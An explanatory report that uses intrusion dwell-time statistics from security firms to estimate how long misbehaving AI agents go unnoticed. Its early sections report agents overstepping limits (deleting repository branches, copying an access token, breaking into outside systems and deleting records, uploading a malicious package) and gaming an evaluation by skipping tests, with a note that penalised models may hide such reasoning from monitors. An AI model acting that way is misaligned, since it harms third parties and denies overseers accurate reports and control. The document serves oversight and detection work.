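# How long will misbehaving AI agents go unnoticed? Lessons from intrusion dwell-time data

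## What does it mean for an AI agent to go unnoticed, and why compare it with a break-in?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent asked to find out why last night's sales figures are missing may open log files, query a database, edit a script, run it again and report back an hour later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as using tools and taking actions "to pursue goals with little to no human oversight". An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it, often not the developer that trained the underlying model.

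Few operators watch every step an agent takes, since an agent that needs constant watching saves little work. An agent can therefore do something its operator would never have allowed, and the operator may learn of it minutes later, months later or never. Security firms have long measured a similar delay between a break-in to a computer network and its discovery. Their figures are the closest thing we have to a long record of how people discover unauthorised activity inside computers.

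### What counts as misbehaviour

Agent misbehaviour means actions that go against what the operator or developer intended or allowed, whatever the cause. An agent misbehaves if it deletes the test that exposed a bug and then reports success, but not if it merely does poor work, such as trying to fix the bug and failing.

Much of this misbehavior is overreach. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps an internal log of such cases. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, an agent copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these cases to the model "being overeager" and taking initiative that the user did not intend.

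Anthropic's (2026) alignment assessment of four cybersecurity incidents describes Claude models that gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records.

Agents also cheat. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI agent that planned in its written reasoning to pass an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. The paper also cites evidence that heavily penalising such reasoning in training can lead a model to hide the behaviour. Concealment is the misbehaviour that matters most for detection, though Anthropic found none in its four incidents.

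Ezell and colleagues trace incidents to flaws in an agent's design or training, to the circumstances in which it works, and to errors in its understanding or decisions. A badly worded request and a malicious instruction planted on a web page can both lead an agent to delete the same file. The cause matters a great deal for preventing a repeat, but how soon anyone notices depends more on what traces the agent's actions leave and who is looking.

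### A record that somebody has to read

Most agents leave a transcript, which is a stored record of their written reasoning, their tool calls and the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, the final state of the world outside the agent. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked a flight, but an operator who reads only that message will not find out whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

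Human intruders leave only scattered traces, while an agent leaves a transcript, so in this respect the agent's investigator has a large advantage. But a transcript helps only if somebody reads it in time. When Anthropic widened its search for cases like its four incidents, the pool contained roughly 481 million transcripts, far more than any team could read. Developers therefore use transcript monitors, programs (usually other AI models) that read transcripts and flag suspicious ones. They also carry out retrospective reviews, which search old transcripts for misbehaviour that everyone missed at the time.

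If misbehaviour goes unnoticed for long enough, the records of it may also expire, and it may then never be noticed. Where the EU's AI Act requires logs, it sets a minimum retention period of six months. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that this period may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that built up gradually.

### The clocks inside a dwell time

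The security industry calls the delay dwell time. Google Cloud, the parent of the security firm Mandiant, describes it as "the period an attacker is on a system from compromise to detection". For an agent, dwell time runs from the start of the misbehaviour to its detection. The word "detection" is ambiguous, because an incident has several dates that could qualify.

In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs an agent that matches supplier invoices to payments. The agent finds a password in a shared folder, uses it to open the payroll database, and starts changing entries there so that the accounts balance.

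| Moment | What happens | Date | Days from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent opens the payroll database and changes its first entry | 2 March | 0 |
| First signal | An automatic alert reports an odd login at night; the engineer on duty takes it for a scheduled job | 5 March | 3 |
| Recognition | A payroll clerk finds salaries that make no sense, and the security team concludes that someone is tampering with the records | 30 March | 28 |
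| Containment | The team changes every payroll password, which shuts the agent out | 1 April | 30 |
| Attribution | The team matches the login times to the agent's transcripts | 6 April | 35 |
| Notice to those affected | The retailer writes to its staff | 20 April | 49 |
| Public disclosure | The retailer publishes an account | 10 June | 100 |

The dwell time is 3 days if it ends at the first signal, meaning the first alert or observation that could have revealed the misbehaviour, whether or not anyone acted on it. It is 28 days if it ends at recognition, when people able to act understand that something is wrong. A reader who knows only the date of the press release would count 100 days.

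These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. The retailer's alarms took three days to produce an alert. Its staff then explained the alert away and took another 25 days to recognise the problem, a delay that a better alarm would not have shortened. Attribution, which means tracing the activity to a particular agent or attacker, took another week. In this case it came after containment, because the team could lock the database without knowing who it was locking out. Recognition is the most useful endpoint for measuring how long an intruder or agent went unnoticed, since nobody can deliberately respond before it. Comparing one organisation's time to first signal with another's time to recognition would make the first look far quicker than it was.

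Real incidents spread out in the same way. OpenAI missed warning signs in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It discovered its part in the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison.

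The start of the delay can be just as hard to determine. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for monitors of coding agents, defines it as the first step at which the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. If that is step *r* and a monitor first flags the run at step *d*, the delay is *d* − *r* steps. Reviewers with security backgrounds agreed well on where the departure came, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But AI models had written these runs to go wrong at a definite step. The departure will be harder to pinpoint when a real agent drifts from interpreting its instructions broadly to clearly exceeding them.

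Agents also differ from intruders in that their activity often stops by itself. An intruder's dwell time usually describes a continuing presence in the network. The test runs in Anthropic's four incidents ended after roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Yet one of the incidents dates from January 2026, and Anthropic did not come across the transcripts that contained it until August. For agents, dwell time covers both the activity itself and the time afterwards until someone discovers it.

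### How incidents come to light

An incident's detection channel is the way it becomes known. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review of the breaches that the firm investigates, distinguishes three channels. In internal detection, the organisation finds the evidence itself. In external notification, an outside party such as a security firm or the police tells the organisation. In the third, the attackers announce themselves, as they do when they want a ransom.

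Agents rarely send ransom notes, as some intruders do, but the effects of their actions can be just as obvious. Felicia and colleagues cite a case from July 2025 in which an AI coding assistant wiped a startup's live database during what should have been routine work. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that left its user's computer unusable. These incidents are self-revealing, because people soon notice the effects whether or not anyone was monitoring. In a quiet incident, nobody sees the effects unless they look. A copied file is still in its place, and a test that an agent passed by cheating looks like any other pass.

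An AI agent's misbehavior can go unnoticed even if the agent doesn't try to hide it. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence, but the January incident still went undiscovered for months because nobody had a reason to open the run.

Channels for detecting a misbehaving agent include a transcript monitor, an infrastructure alert (an automatic warning from servers or networks, like the one about the odd login), a user who notices something wrong, and a victim outside the organisation. In the retailer's case, the alert gave the first signal and recognition came later, through the clerk. A report that credits one channel with "detection" therefore needs to specify whether that means the first signal or recognition.

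### What delay costs

Some harm is complete as soon as it happens. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, finding out an hour sooner saves little. In many other cases, the damage grows until somebody intervenes. Felicia and colleagues give the example of two monitors with the same score on standard accuracy measures. One raises its alert at step 4 of a 20-step run, with 80% of the steps remaining. The other raises its alert at the last step, when it can only help explain what went wrong.

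Harm can also spread beyond the run. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The longer such a package stays online, the more people may install it.

Repair also becomes harder. Mandiant advises organisations to remove an intruder while the intrusion is confined to one machine, because that works much better than trying to recover after it has progressed. It adds that a victim whose logs don't go back to the start of the intrusion may have to assume, and disclose, the worst case. An operator who discovers an agent's old misdeed after the transcripts are gone would face the same problem.

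### Forecasting from similar cases

Forecasting from a reference class means predicting a new case from the record of similar past ones. For example, a family that wants to know how long its new kitchen will take can add up the builder's estimates for each job, or ask how long the builder's last twenty kitchens took. The past times are often the better guide because they include delays from burst pipes and late deliveries, which the estimates leave out.

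The hard part is choosing the class. Kitchens by the same builder in the same kind of house closely resemble the new one, but there may be only three of them. All building work in the country gives thousands of cases, but most are irrelevant. For misbehaving agents, the closest class is agent incidents with published dates, and there are very few of these. Intrusions by people provide far more cases. Mandiant has drawn on its investigations for reports on intrusions for 17 years, and the latest is based on more than 500,000 hours of work in 2025, according to the firm's announcement, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026).

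Intrusions are also an obvious comparison because an intruder and a misbehaving agent both take unauthorised actions inside computer systems, amid legitimate activity. Mandiant describes long-term intruders who use a system's built-in tools to blend in with ordinary administration. An agent blends in without trying, since its operator gave it those tools and expects it to use them. Both are discovered in similar ways, through logs, people who notice something odd, or damage.

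The comparison with a break-in is imperfect. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that ordinary security reporting assumes a malicious attacker and treats the system's operator as the victim. With a misbehaving agent, the operator's own tool does the damage, and the victim may be a stranger. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for agents, also cautions that published dwell times describe whole breaches and often span days to months, so they can't be compared directly with the time a monitor needs to react to a single step. A monitor that flags a command within seconds has produced a first signal, but dwell time should measure the time until someone understands that signal.

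Even with these faults, the reference class can supply a starting estimate to adjust up or down for the known differences. For agents, we need to estimate how long misbehaviour is likely to continue before people able to act recognise it, and which channel will probably reveal it. Mandiant's latest median dwell time for intrusions, 14 days, is a starting figure for the first estimate. For the second, the firm also counts how often victims find an intrusion themselves and how often they hear of it from somebody else.

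## How long do intruders go unnoticed, and what has changed the figure?

In 2011, the median intrusion that Mandiant investigated had gone on for 416 days before anyone detected it. In 2025, the median was 14 days. Most of this fall appears to come from people discovering intruders sooner, but part of it came from the growth of ransomware. Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, so the victim soon hears about the intrusion from them. The growth of these attacks would have lowered the median even if nobody had become better at noticing intruders.

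### What the median measures

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* report counts dwell time in days from the first evidence of malicious activity, so the count can go back only as far as the evidence does. The median is the middle value when the cases are ordered by length.

The cases come from Mandiant's own consulting work on targeted attacks. According to Google Cloud, the 14-day figure covers January to December 2025 and more than 500,000 hours of investigation, compared with more than 450,000 hours for 2024. The published percentages imply that the 2025 data include at least 400 or so intrusions with known dates, because the longest time band holds 0.2% of the cases and a single case in a sample smaller than 400 would be more than 0.25%.

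The reporting period has also changed. The figure for 2020 covers October 2019 to September 2020, according to SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor*. Kutscher (2022) explained in *M-Trends 2022* that the figure for 2021 covers the following fifteen months. Because the periods differ and there are perhaps a few hundred cases a year, a one-day change in the figure probably means little.

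| Year | Median days | Year | Median days | Year | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 2016 | 99 | 2021 | 21 |
| 2012 | 243 | 2017 | 101 | 2022 | 16 |
| 2013 | 229 | 2018 | 78 | 2023 | 10 |
| 2014 | 205 | 2019 | 56 | 2024 | 11 |
| 2015 | 146 | 2020 | 24 | 2025 | 14 |

The median dwell time halved between 2011 and 2014, stalled at around 100 days in 2016 and 2017, and then fell again. The largest proportional drop in a single year came in 2020, when the median fell 57%, from 56 days to 24. It reached its lowest point, 10 days, in 2023.

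A median doesn't show how long the longer half of the cases lasted, so the table below gives the distribution, which Mandiant has published by time band for 2018 onwards. Each row shows the percentage of that year's cases in each band.

| Year | Up to a week | 8–30 days | 1–6 months | 6–12 months | 1–5 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 36.0 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 |
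| 2019 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 29.2 | 9.3 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| 2020 | 35.3 | 17.2 | 26.7 | 6.6 | 13.0 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | 37.4 | 17.7 | 26.2 | 10.7 | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| 2022 | 42.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| 2023 | 43.3 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| 2024 | 45.1 | 17.6 | 23.9 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| 2025 | 41.5 | 20.1 | 26.7 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 0.2 |

Very long intrusions have become rarer. In 2018, 32% of intrusions went undetected for more than six months, compared with fewer than 12% in 2025. Although the median is two weeks, 38% of intrusions in 2025 still went undetected for more than a month.

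### Four months for spies, nine days for ransomware

The length of an intrusion depends heavily on what the intruder wants. Spies want to stay, so they avoid anything a victim would notice. They rely on built-in tools, install little malware of their own, and remove their traces. Mandiant puts the median dwell time for espionage at 122 days.

The median is also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get hired by foreign companies and whose wages go to the North Korean regime. Such a worker has a real account and a real job, and aims to keep collecting the salary for as long as possible. In several of Mandiant's cases this went on for more than a year.

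Intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor, a hidden program that let them return and issue commands, went undetected even longer. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, report an average of 393 days and attribute the backdoor's use to suspected China-linked groups. The intruders installed it on network appliances that can't run ordinary security software and that security teams often don't monitor or inventory. In several cases they had already removed it, and investigators found it only by examining old backups.

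The 393-day figure for BRICKSTORM is an average and the 122-day figure for ordinary espionage is a median, so they don't show that BRICKSTORM cases lasted three times as long. A few cases lasting several years can raise an average a lot but barely change a median. The start dates are also uncertain, because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Yoder and colleagues found that in many cases the evidence of the original break-in had expired.

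Ransomware has a far shorter median of nine days, and the 2025 data contain no ransomware case that lasted more than a year. When victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers, the median was five days. That figure measures how long the attackers took to prepare, and it would be the same if the victim had no security team. According to The Cyber Post, Steven Stone, a director at Mandiant, likewise said of the 2021 figures that ransomware may be detected quickly simply because the attackers set it off.

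A short dwell time, such as three days, doesn't mean that the victim caught the intruder before data was stolen, either. In *Nowhere, man* (2026), the latest edition of its Active Adversary Report, the security firm Sophos found that attackers stole data a little over three days after an attack began, and that detection followed less than two hours after the theft.

### Why the median fell

Many people credit better detection for the drop in dwell time. Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* lists improved detection tools, new policies and bigger security budgets among the possible causes. Reed (2023) describes security teams adopting endpoint detection and response, software that watches what programs do on each laptop or server and alerts the team to suspicious behaviour. Before such software, a team might have learned of an intruder only when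 something broke. The BRICKSTORM cases fit this explanation, since those intruders went unnoticed for more than a year on devices that the software doesn't cover. But they were also unusually skilled, so we can't tell from these cases how much of the delay came from the missing software.

Earlier warnings from outsiders may also have helped. For intrusions that victims heard about from outsiders, the median dwell time fell from 320 days in 2015 to 11 in 2024, then rose to 25 in 2025. The share of cases reported by outsiders did not grow.

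Attackers have also sped up, which shortens dwell time even when defenders are no more attentive. An attacker who needs three days to steal data and demand money will have a shorter dwell time than one who needs three weeks. Sophos attributes its low recent figures to both attackers and defenders, and concludes that attackers are probably now moving about as fast as they can.

The remaining explanation is the spread of ransomware. According to Communications Today, Mandiant named it as a likely cause of the falling median in 2022, alongside better visibility and response. Ransomware is the clearest example of a self-revealing incident, and a larger share of such incidents lowers the median.

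### A falling median with no faster detection

Suppose a security firm investigates 100 intrusions a year. Some are ransomware, which victims always discover after 5 days. The rest are quiet, and equal fifths of them come to light after 10, 30, 60, 120 and 300 days. From one year to the next, these delays stay the same, but the number of ransomware cases grows from 10 to 30.

| Type and delay | Cases in year 1 | Cases in year 2 |
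|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, 5 days | 10 | 30 |
| Quiet, 10 days | 18 | 14 |
| Quiet, 30 days | 18 | 14 |
| Quiet, 60 days | 18 | 14 |
| Quiet, 120 days | 18 | 14 |
| Quiet, 300 days | 18 | 14 |
| **Median of all cases** | **60 days** | **30 days** |

The median is the middle value when the 100 cases are ordered by dwell time. In year 1, only 46 cases are discovered within 30 days, so the median is 60 days. In year 2, 58 are, so the median falls to 30 days. The overall median has halved, yet the median for ransomware is still 5 days and the median for quiet intrusions is still 60. A firm that reported only the overall figure could mistakenly but sincerely claim that victims were detecting intruders twice as fast.

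According to SecurityBrief UK, Sophos's median dwell time fell from four days to two in its April 2025 report because the firm had added cases from customers whose networks it monitors. The median could halve this way without anyone detecting intruders faster.

Similarly, if AI agents started deleting more databases, which users notice at once, the median time to discover agent misbehaviour would fall, even if agents that quietly copied files went unnoticed for as long as before.

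### How much of the fall was ransomware?

The example shows that ransomware could have lowered the median, but not by how much. Mandiant's 2020 figures allow a rough estimate. Ransomware rose from 14% of its cases in 2019 to 25% in 2020, while the overall median fell from 56 days to 24. SecurityWeek gives the 2020 medians as 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for all other cases.

The regional figures also suggest that ransomware lowers the median dwell time. In the Americas, where ransomware made up more than 27% of cases, the median fell from 60 days to 17. In the Asia-Pacific region, where the number of ransomware cases fell, the median rose from 54 days to 76.

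But ransomware explains only part of the fall in 2020. That year, 78% of ransomware intrusions came to light within 30 days, compared with 44% of the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days*. With ransomware at 25% of cases, the share of all intrusions discovered within 30 days is

0.25 × 78% + 0.75 × 44% = 52.5%,

which matches the table of time bands. If ransomware had stayed at 14%, the share would have been

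0.14 × 78% + 0.86 × 44% = 48.8%.

Slightly fewer than half the cases would then have been discovered within 30 days, so the median would have been a little over 30 days instead of 24, still far below the previous year's 56. By this estimate, the growth of ransomware accounts for perhaps a quarter of that year's fall.

Ransomware explains even less of what happened before and after. In 2019, almost 70% of all cases were discovered within six months. Even if that included every ransomware case, about 65% of the other cases must also have been discovered within six months. The median without ransomware was therefore under six months in 2019, compared with an overall median of more than thirteen months in 2011.

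After 2020, ransomware became less common in Mandiant's caseload, but the median dwell time kept falling. Ransomware's share of cases fell from 23% in 2021 to 18% in 2022, as Reed notes, while the median fell from 21 days to 16. By 2025, ransomware made up only 13% of cases. Other intrusions were also discovered sooner, with 59% found within 30 days in 2025, up from 44% in 2020.

This is good evidence that something other than ransomware shortened the delay, though it doesn't prove that defenders improved. The non-ransomware group includes attackers who steal data and threaten to publish it, and they also announce themselves. If these attackers became more common, they would have lowered the group's median in the same way.

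The recent rise from 11 days to 14 seems to reflect the opposite change in mix. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups that Mandiant encountered, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. These are percentages of groups, and one group may be behind many intrusions. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers, but Kutscher's explanation is that attackers are probably getting better at evading defences.

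The time bands fit a change in the mix of cases better than a general improvement in hiding. The share of cases lasting one to six months grew from 23.9% to 26.7%, and the 122-day medians for spies and IT workers fall in that band. The share lasting more than six months shrank, though it would probably have grown too if attackers in general had become better at hiding.

### Why Sophos reports three days and IBM reports 183

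Other firms publish very different numbers. The latest median from Sophos is 3 days. IBM's annual study with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, gives an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The total of 247 days was up 2.5%, the first increase after five years of improvement, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

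| | Mandiant | Sophos | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January to December 2025 | November 2024 to October 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Evidence | The firm's investigations of targeted attacks | 661 of the firm's cases | Interviews about breaches at 602 organisations |
| Statistic | Median | Median | Mean |
| End of the count | Detection | Detection | Identification or containment |
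| Result | 14 days | 3 days | 183 or 247 days |

Sophos and Mandiant differ mainly in their clients. In the Sophos data, 84% of cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and more than half from organisations with 250 or fewer. Mandiant's largest groups of clients are technology and financial companies, which are more attractive to spies.

In 69% of the Sophos cases, the firm was already monitoring the customer's network, and the median dwell time was 2 days. For organisations that called Sophos in to respond to an incident, as Mandiant's clients typically do, it was 5 days, or 6 excluding ransomware. The difference suggests that continuous monitoring helps, although customers who pay for it may also be more careful in other ways.

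The gap between Mandiant and IBM is much larger, though IBM's total of 247 days exaggerates it. That total includes time after detection, when dwell time ends, so the figure to compare with Mandiant's 14 days is 183. The two studies also cover different events. IBM's participants had all suffered a data breach, while Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40% of its cases. IBM also relies on interviews, whereas Mandiant's investigators examine the systems themselves.

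Even so, much of the gap may come from comparing a mean with a median. Mandiant doesn't give a mean for all its cases, but one can be estimated from its time bands. If every 2025 case had lasted the minimum time in its band, the mean would still have been about 45 days, three times the median of two weeks. If every case had lasted the midpoint of its band, the mean would have been around 115 days.

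For a forecast about AI agents, the median is the better guide to how long a typical case goes unnoticed. The mean matters more for harm that builds up over time, because a few long cases account for most of the days intruders spend undetected. In both estimates above, the 12% of intrusions that lasted more than six months account for over 70% of those days.

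## Who notices intrusions, and does the answer affect the delay?

In 2025, just over half of the organisations in Mandiant's investigations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves, after a median of 9 days. When an outside party such as the police or a security firm told them, the median was 25 days. Outsiders tend to find the intrusions that the victim's own monitoring has missed, so the two medians cover different kinds of intrusion, and the 16-day gap doesn't show how much faster internal monitoring is.

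### How victims find out

Mandiant credits each case to whoever produced the first evidence that something was wrong.

| Source of the first evidence | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware, 2024 | Ransomware, 2025 | Other intrusions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or tools | 43% | 52% | 30% | 41% | 53% |
| An outside party | 43% | 34% | 21% | 15% | 37% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 49% | 44% | 10% |

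Ransomware victims most often learn of the intrusion from the attacker. But ransomware made up only 13% of the 2025 cases, so these percentages imply that about three in five of the attackers who announced themselves had not used it. Many of these attackers probably stole data and threatened to publish it. They can wait longer before contacting the victim, because stealing data doesn't stop the victim's systems from working. In one campaign that Kutscher describes, the attackers broke into companies' business software in August 2025 and sent their extortion emails in September.

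The internal share rose from 6% in 2011 to 37% in 2012, peaked at 62% in 2017, and was back at 37% in 2022. Kutscher interprets the latest rise, from 43% to 52%, as a sign that organisations are getting better at seeing what happens in their own systems. That may be right, but the share also rises when outsiders report fewer cases, and it was higher in 2017, when intrusions lasted far longer.

The shares also depend on whose cases we count. Ransomware appears in 48% of the more than 22,000 breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). If victims in that larger group found out in the same ways as Mandiant's clients, attackers would have revealed about 26% of the breaches, outsiders another 26%, and the victims themselves 47%. These estimates are rough because Verizon collects some of its data in bulk from the activity of ransomware gangs, which probably inflates ransomware's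 share of the breaches.

### What the categories contain

Internal detection covers several different events. An endpoint alert comes from the software that watches laptops and servers. An anomaly alert is triggered by a departure from the usual pattern, such as an account suddenly downloading thousands of customer records, even if it matches no known threat. In threat hunting, analysts search for intruders without waiting for an alert. They might list every program running on the company's computers and investigate the rarest. Internal detection also includes staff reports, such as an accountant asking why a colleague on holiday has just approved an invoice.

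These routes work at different speeds. An alert can come within seconds, but a hunt can't find anything until someone decides to start one. Mandiant doesn't publish separate delays for them, so its nine-day figure combines them all.

Someone also has to act on an alert. Kutscher describes security teams that receive so many minor alerts that they stop paying attention, or close them in bulk without analysing them. At one of Mandiant's clients, an employee downloaded a fake copy of a popular program, and a ransomware gang used it to enter the network, steal a large amount of customer data and lock the company's systems. While Mandiant was still helping with the recovery, someone at the company ran another fake program, and a second gang got in. This time the security team removed the intruders within two hours, which Mandiant attributes to the team being more vigilant after the first attack.

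External notification is just as mixed, and includes reports from police, security firms, business partners and national computer emergency response teams. A customer who finds their own data on a criminal website and complains would also count. These outsiders don't depend on the victim's tools, so they can find intruders that those tools can't detect.

### The delay for each source

In 2025, the median dwell time was 9 days when the victim detected the intrusion internally, 7 when the attacker revealed it, and 25 when an outside party reported it, although one chart in the Mandiant report gives 26 for outside reports. The corresponding medians for 2024 were 10, 5 and 26 days, according to *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025).

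Outsiders therefore took about the same time to notice intrusions in both years, which doesn't fit the rise from 11 to 25 days in Mandiant's longer series, shown below.

| Year | Share found internally | Median days, internal | Median days, external |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 47% | 56 | 320 |
| 2016 | 53% | 80 | 107 |
| 2017 | 62% | 57.5 | 186 |
| 2018 | 59% | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2019 | 47% | 30 | 141 |
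| 2020 | 59% | 12 | 73 |
| 2021 | 53% | 18 | 28 |
| 2022 | 37% | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 46% | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 43% | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 52% | 9 | 25 |

The apparent doubling, from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, probably comes from a change in what Mandiant counted, so it doesn't show that outsiders became slower. The 2024 figure must include messages from attackers, since outside parties alone took 26 days. The 2025 figure probably excludes them. If it included them, almost no attacker could have announced itself between the eighth day and the 25th, which is unlikely.

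Internal detection had the shorter median delay in every year, but the gap shrank from 264 days in 2015 to 27 days in 2016, then grew to more than 128 days in 2017. The kinds of intrusion that reached the police and security firms probably changed, since it's hard to believe that these organizations became so much quicker in one year and so much slower in the next.

### Why outsiders look slow

Suppose a company suffers 100 intrusions. Its software catches 60 of them after 9 days. The other 40 intruders stay on devices that the software doesn't cover, and an outside security firm reports them after 25 days. The median delay is 16 days shorter for internal detection, but the software would never have caught those 40 intruders. They would have stayed longer without the outside firm, so its reports shortened the delay in all 40 cases, despite their longer median.

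The outside firm's record may also understate how quickly it detects intruders. It might have spotted some of the first 60 on day 12, but the company had already removed them by then, so the firm's record contains only the cases that were left.

This is a selection effect, meaning the two groups of cases differed before anyone detected anything. The victims may differ too. An organisation with hardly any monitoring will hear about most of its intrusions from outsiders, and hear late, even if those outsiders work fast.

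Ransomware cases offer a partial test of whether internal detection is simply faster, because they resemble one another more than intrusions in general do. Kutscher gives a median of 12 days for ransomware intrusions that victims found themselves, compared with 8 for those that outsiders reported and 5 for those that the attackers revealed, so internal detection was the slowest. One possible reason is that the fastest gangs announce themselves before the security team notices anything, which leaves the team to find the slower ones. The evidence is thin, because the published percentages imply only about 54 ransomware cases, of which outsiders reported about eight.

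The regional figures also vary too much for the gap to be a fixed property of the channels. Here, the external category includes messages from attackers.

| Region, 2025 | Share found internally | Median days, internal | Median days, external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 50% | 9 | 17 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 60% | 19 | 21 |
| Japan and Asia-Pacific | 49% | 7 | 38 |

In Japan and Asia-Pacific, the external median had been 10 days in 2024. Mandiant attributes the rise to intruders who put stealth first, including spies and fraudsters who studied a company for months before diverting a payment. If Mandiant is right, outsiders took longer to notice because the intrusions were harder to detect. But the region had only about 50 cases in total, so a few long intrusions could have raised the median a lot.

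The evidence is mixed on whether finding a larger share of intrusions internally shortens the overall median delay. Between 2024 and 2025, the internal share rose by almost 20 percentage points both in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and in Japan and Asia-Pacific. The overall median fell by seven days in Europe, the Middle East and Africa but rose by nine days in Japan and Asia-Pacific. Worldwide, the three largest proportional falls in the median, in 2012, 2020 and 2023, all came in years when the internal share grew, which is some evidence that better monitoring helps. But the median also fell in six of the seven years when the internal share shrank.

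IBM's annual survey includes a similar comparison. Internal teams identified and contained breaches about 15% faster than external providers did, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. These providers are contractors that a company hires, not outsiders who call with a warning, and the figure includes the time to contain the breach. The comparison also has the same weakness as the previous one, since companies may hire contractors for their worst breaches or because they have no security team of their own.

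Internal monitoring probably is faster than relying on outsiders. An outsider has to come across the evidence, work out whose network it concerns, and reach someone there who takes the warning seriously. None of these steps is needed when an alert goes off on the company's own server. We can't tell from the published data how large this advantage is. To measure it, we would need to compare internal and external detection on similar intrusions at similar victims, for example on espionage alone, but Mandiant doesn't break down its espionage cases by who found them.

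The same caution applies to AI agents. An operator that installs a transcript monitor shouldn't expect to find all misbehaviour as quickly as the monitor finds the cases it flags. If the monitor misses a type of misbehaviour, those cases will go unnoticed until another channel catches them, and the delay will make that channel look slow.

### What outsiders can see that the victim can't

Outsiders can sometimes find network access for sale or stolen data online while the victim's own systems show nothing unusual. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access on underground forums. Their advertisements describe the victim's location, industry and revenue. Ransomware gangs also run leak sites, where they publish data from companies that refuse to pay. An investigator who reads these forums and sites may be able to identify and warn the victim. A warning prompted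 by an advertisement can give the victim time to act before the buyer does any damage.

Such warnings may be getting rarer. Kutscher reports that the median time between a specialist's break-in and a second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because specialists increasingly install the second group's tools during the break-in. If specialists never advertise the access, outsiders won't see an advertisement that reveals the break-in.

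An outsider can also compare victims. A strange login that may mean nothing at one company suggests an attacker when it appears at six. Google's threat intelligence group, which works with Mandiant, started tracking 83 campaigns in 2025, each a set of related intrusions at several targets. Once investigators understand one intrusion in a campaign, they can look for the same traces elsewhere and warn organisations that have noticed nothing.

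Suppliers can similarly see activity across many customers. Verizon describes a campaign in which attackers obtained the digital keys that Salesloft Drift, a sales application, used to connect to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. The attackers used the keys to copy the customers' data. To any one customer, this would have looked much like an approved application working normally. The suppliers were better placed to see the same thing happening to many customers at once.

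Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, up from 30% a year earlier. Verizon includes cases where the third party only made the flawed software that let the attackers in. Software makers often can't see what happens on their customers' machines, so the 48% figure doesn't measure how often a supplier could have raised the alarm.

AI developers can see some attackers at work even earlier. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 attackers it had caught misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker had sought help with about 15 techniques. A developer may therefore notice an attack while the attacker is still preparing it, although the developer may not know the target.

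When the model itself misbehaves, the developer has the same advantage over the operator. An operator sees only what its own agents do, and may dismiss an odd action as a one-off mistake. If its customer agreements allow it to read transcripts, a developer can find the same odd action in runs for hundreds of operators, which gives it much better reason to investigate.

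## What do published dwell times leave out?

Published dwell times probably understate how long intruders go unnoticed. A security firm can time an intrusion only after somebody has discovered it, and even then the evidence may not show when it started. Most of these errors shorten the published figure, though which clients a firm serves could lengthen or shorten it. Researchers who study epidemics and software flaws face the same problems and have found partial fixes.

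### Intrusions that nobody finds

Published dwell times leave out undiscovered intrusions, because nobody hires an investigator for an intrusion they don't know about. This makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. We don't know how many such cases there are, but we can work out how much a given number of them would lengthen the typical delay.

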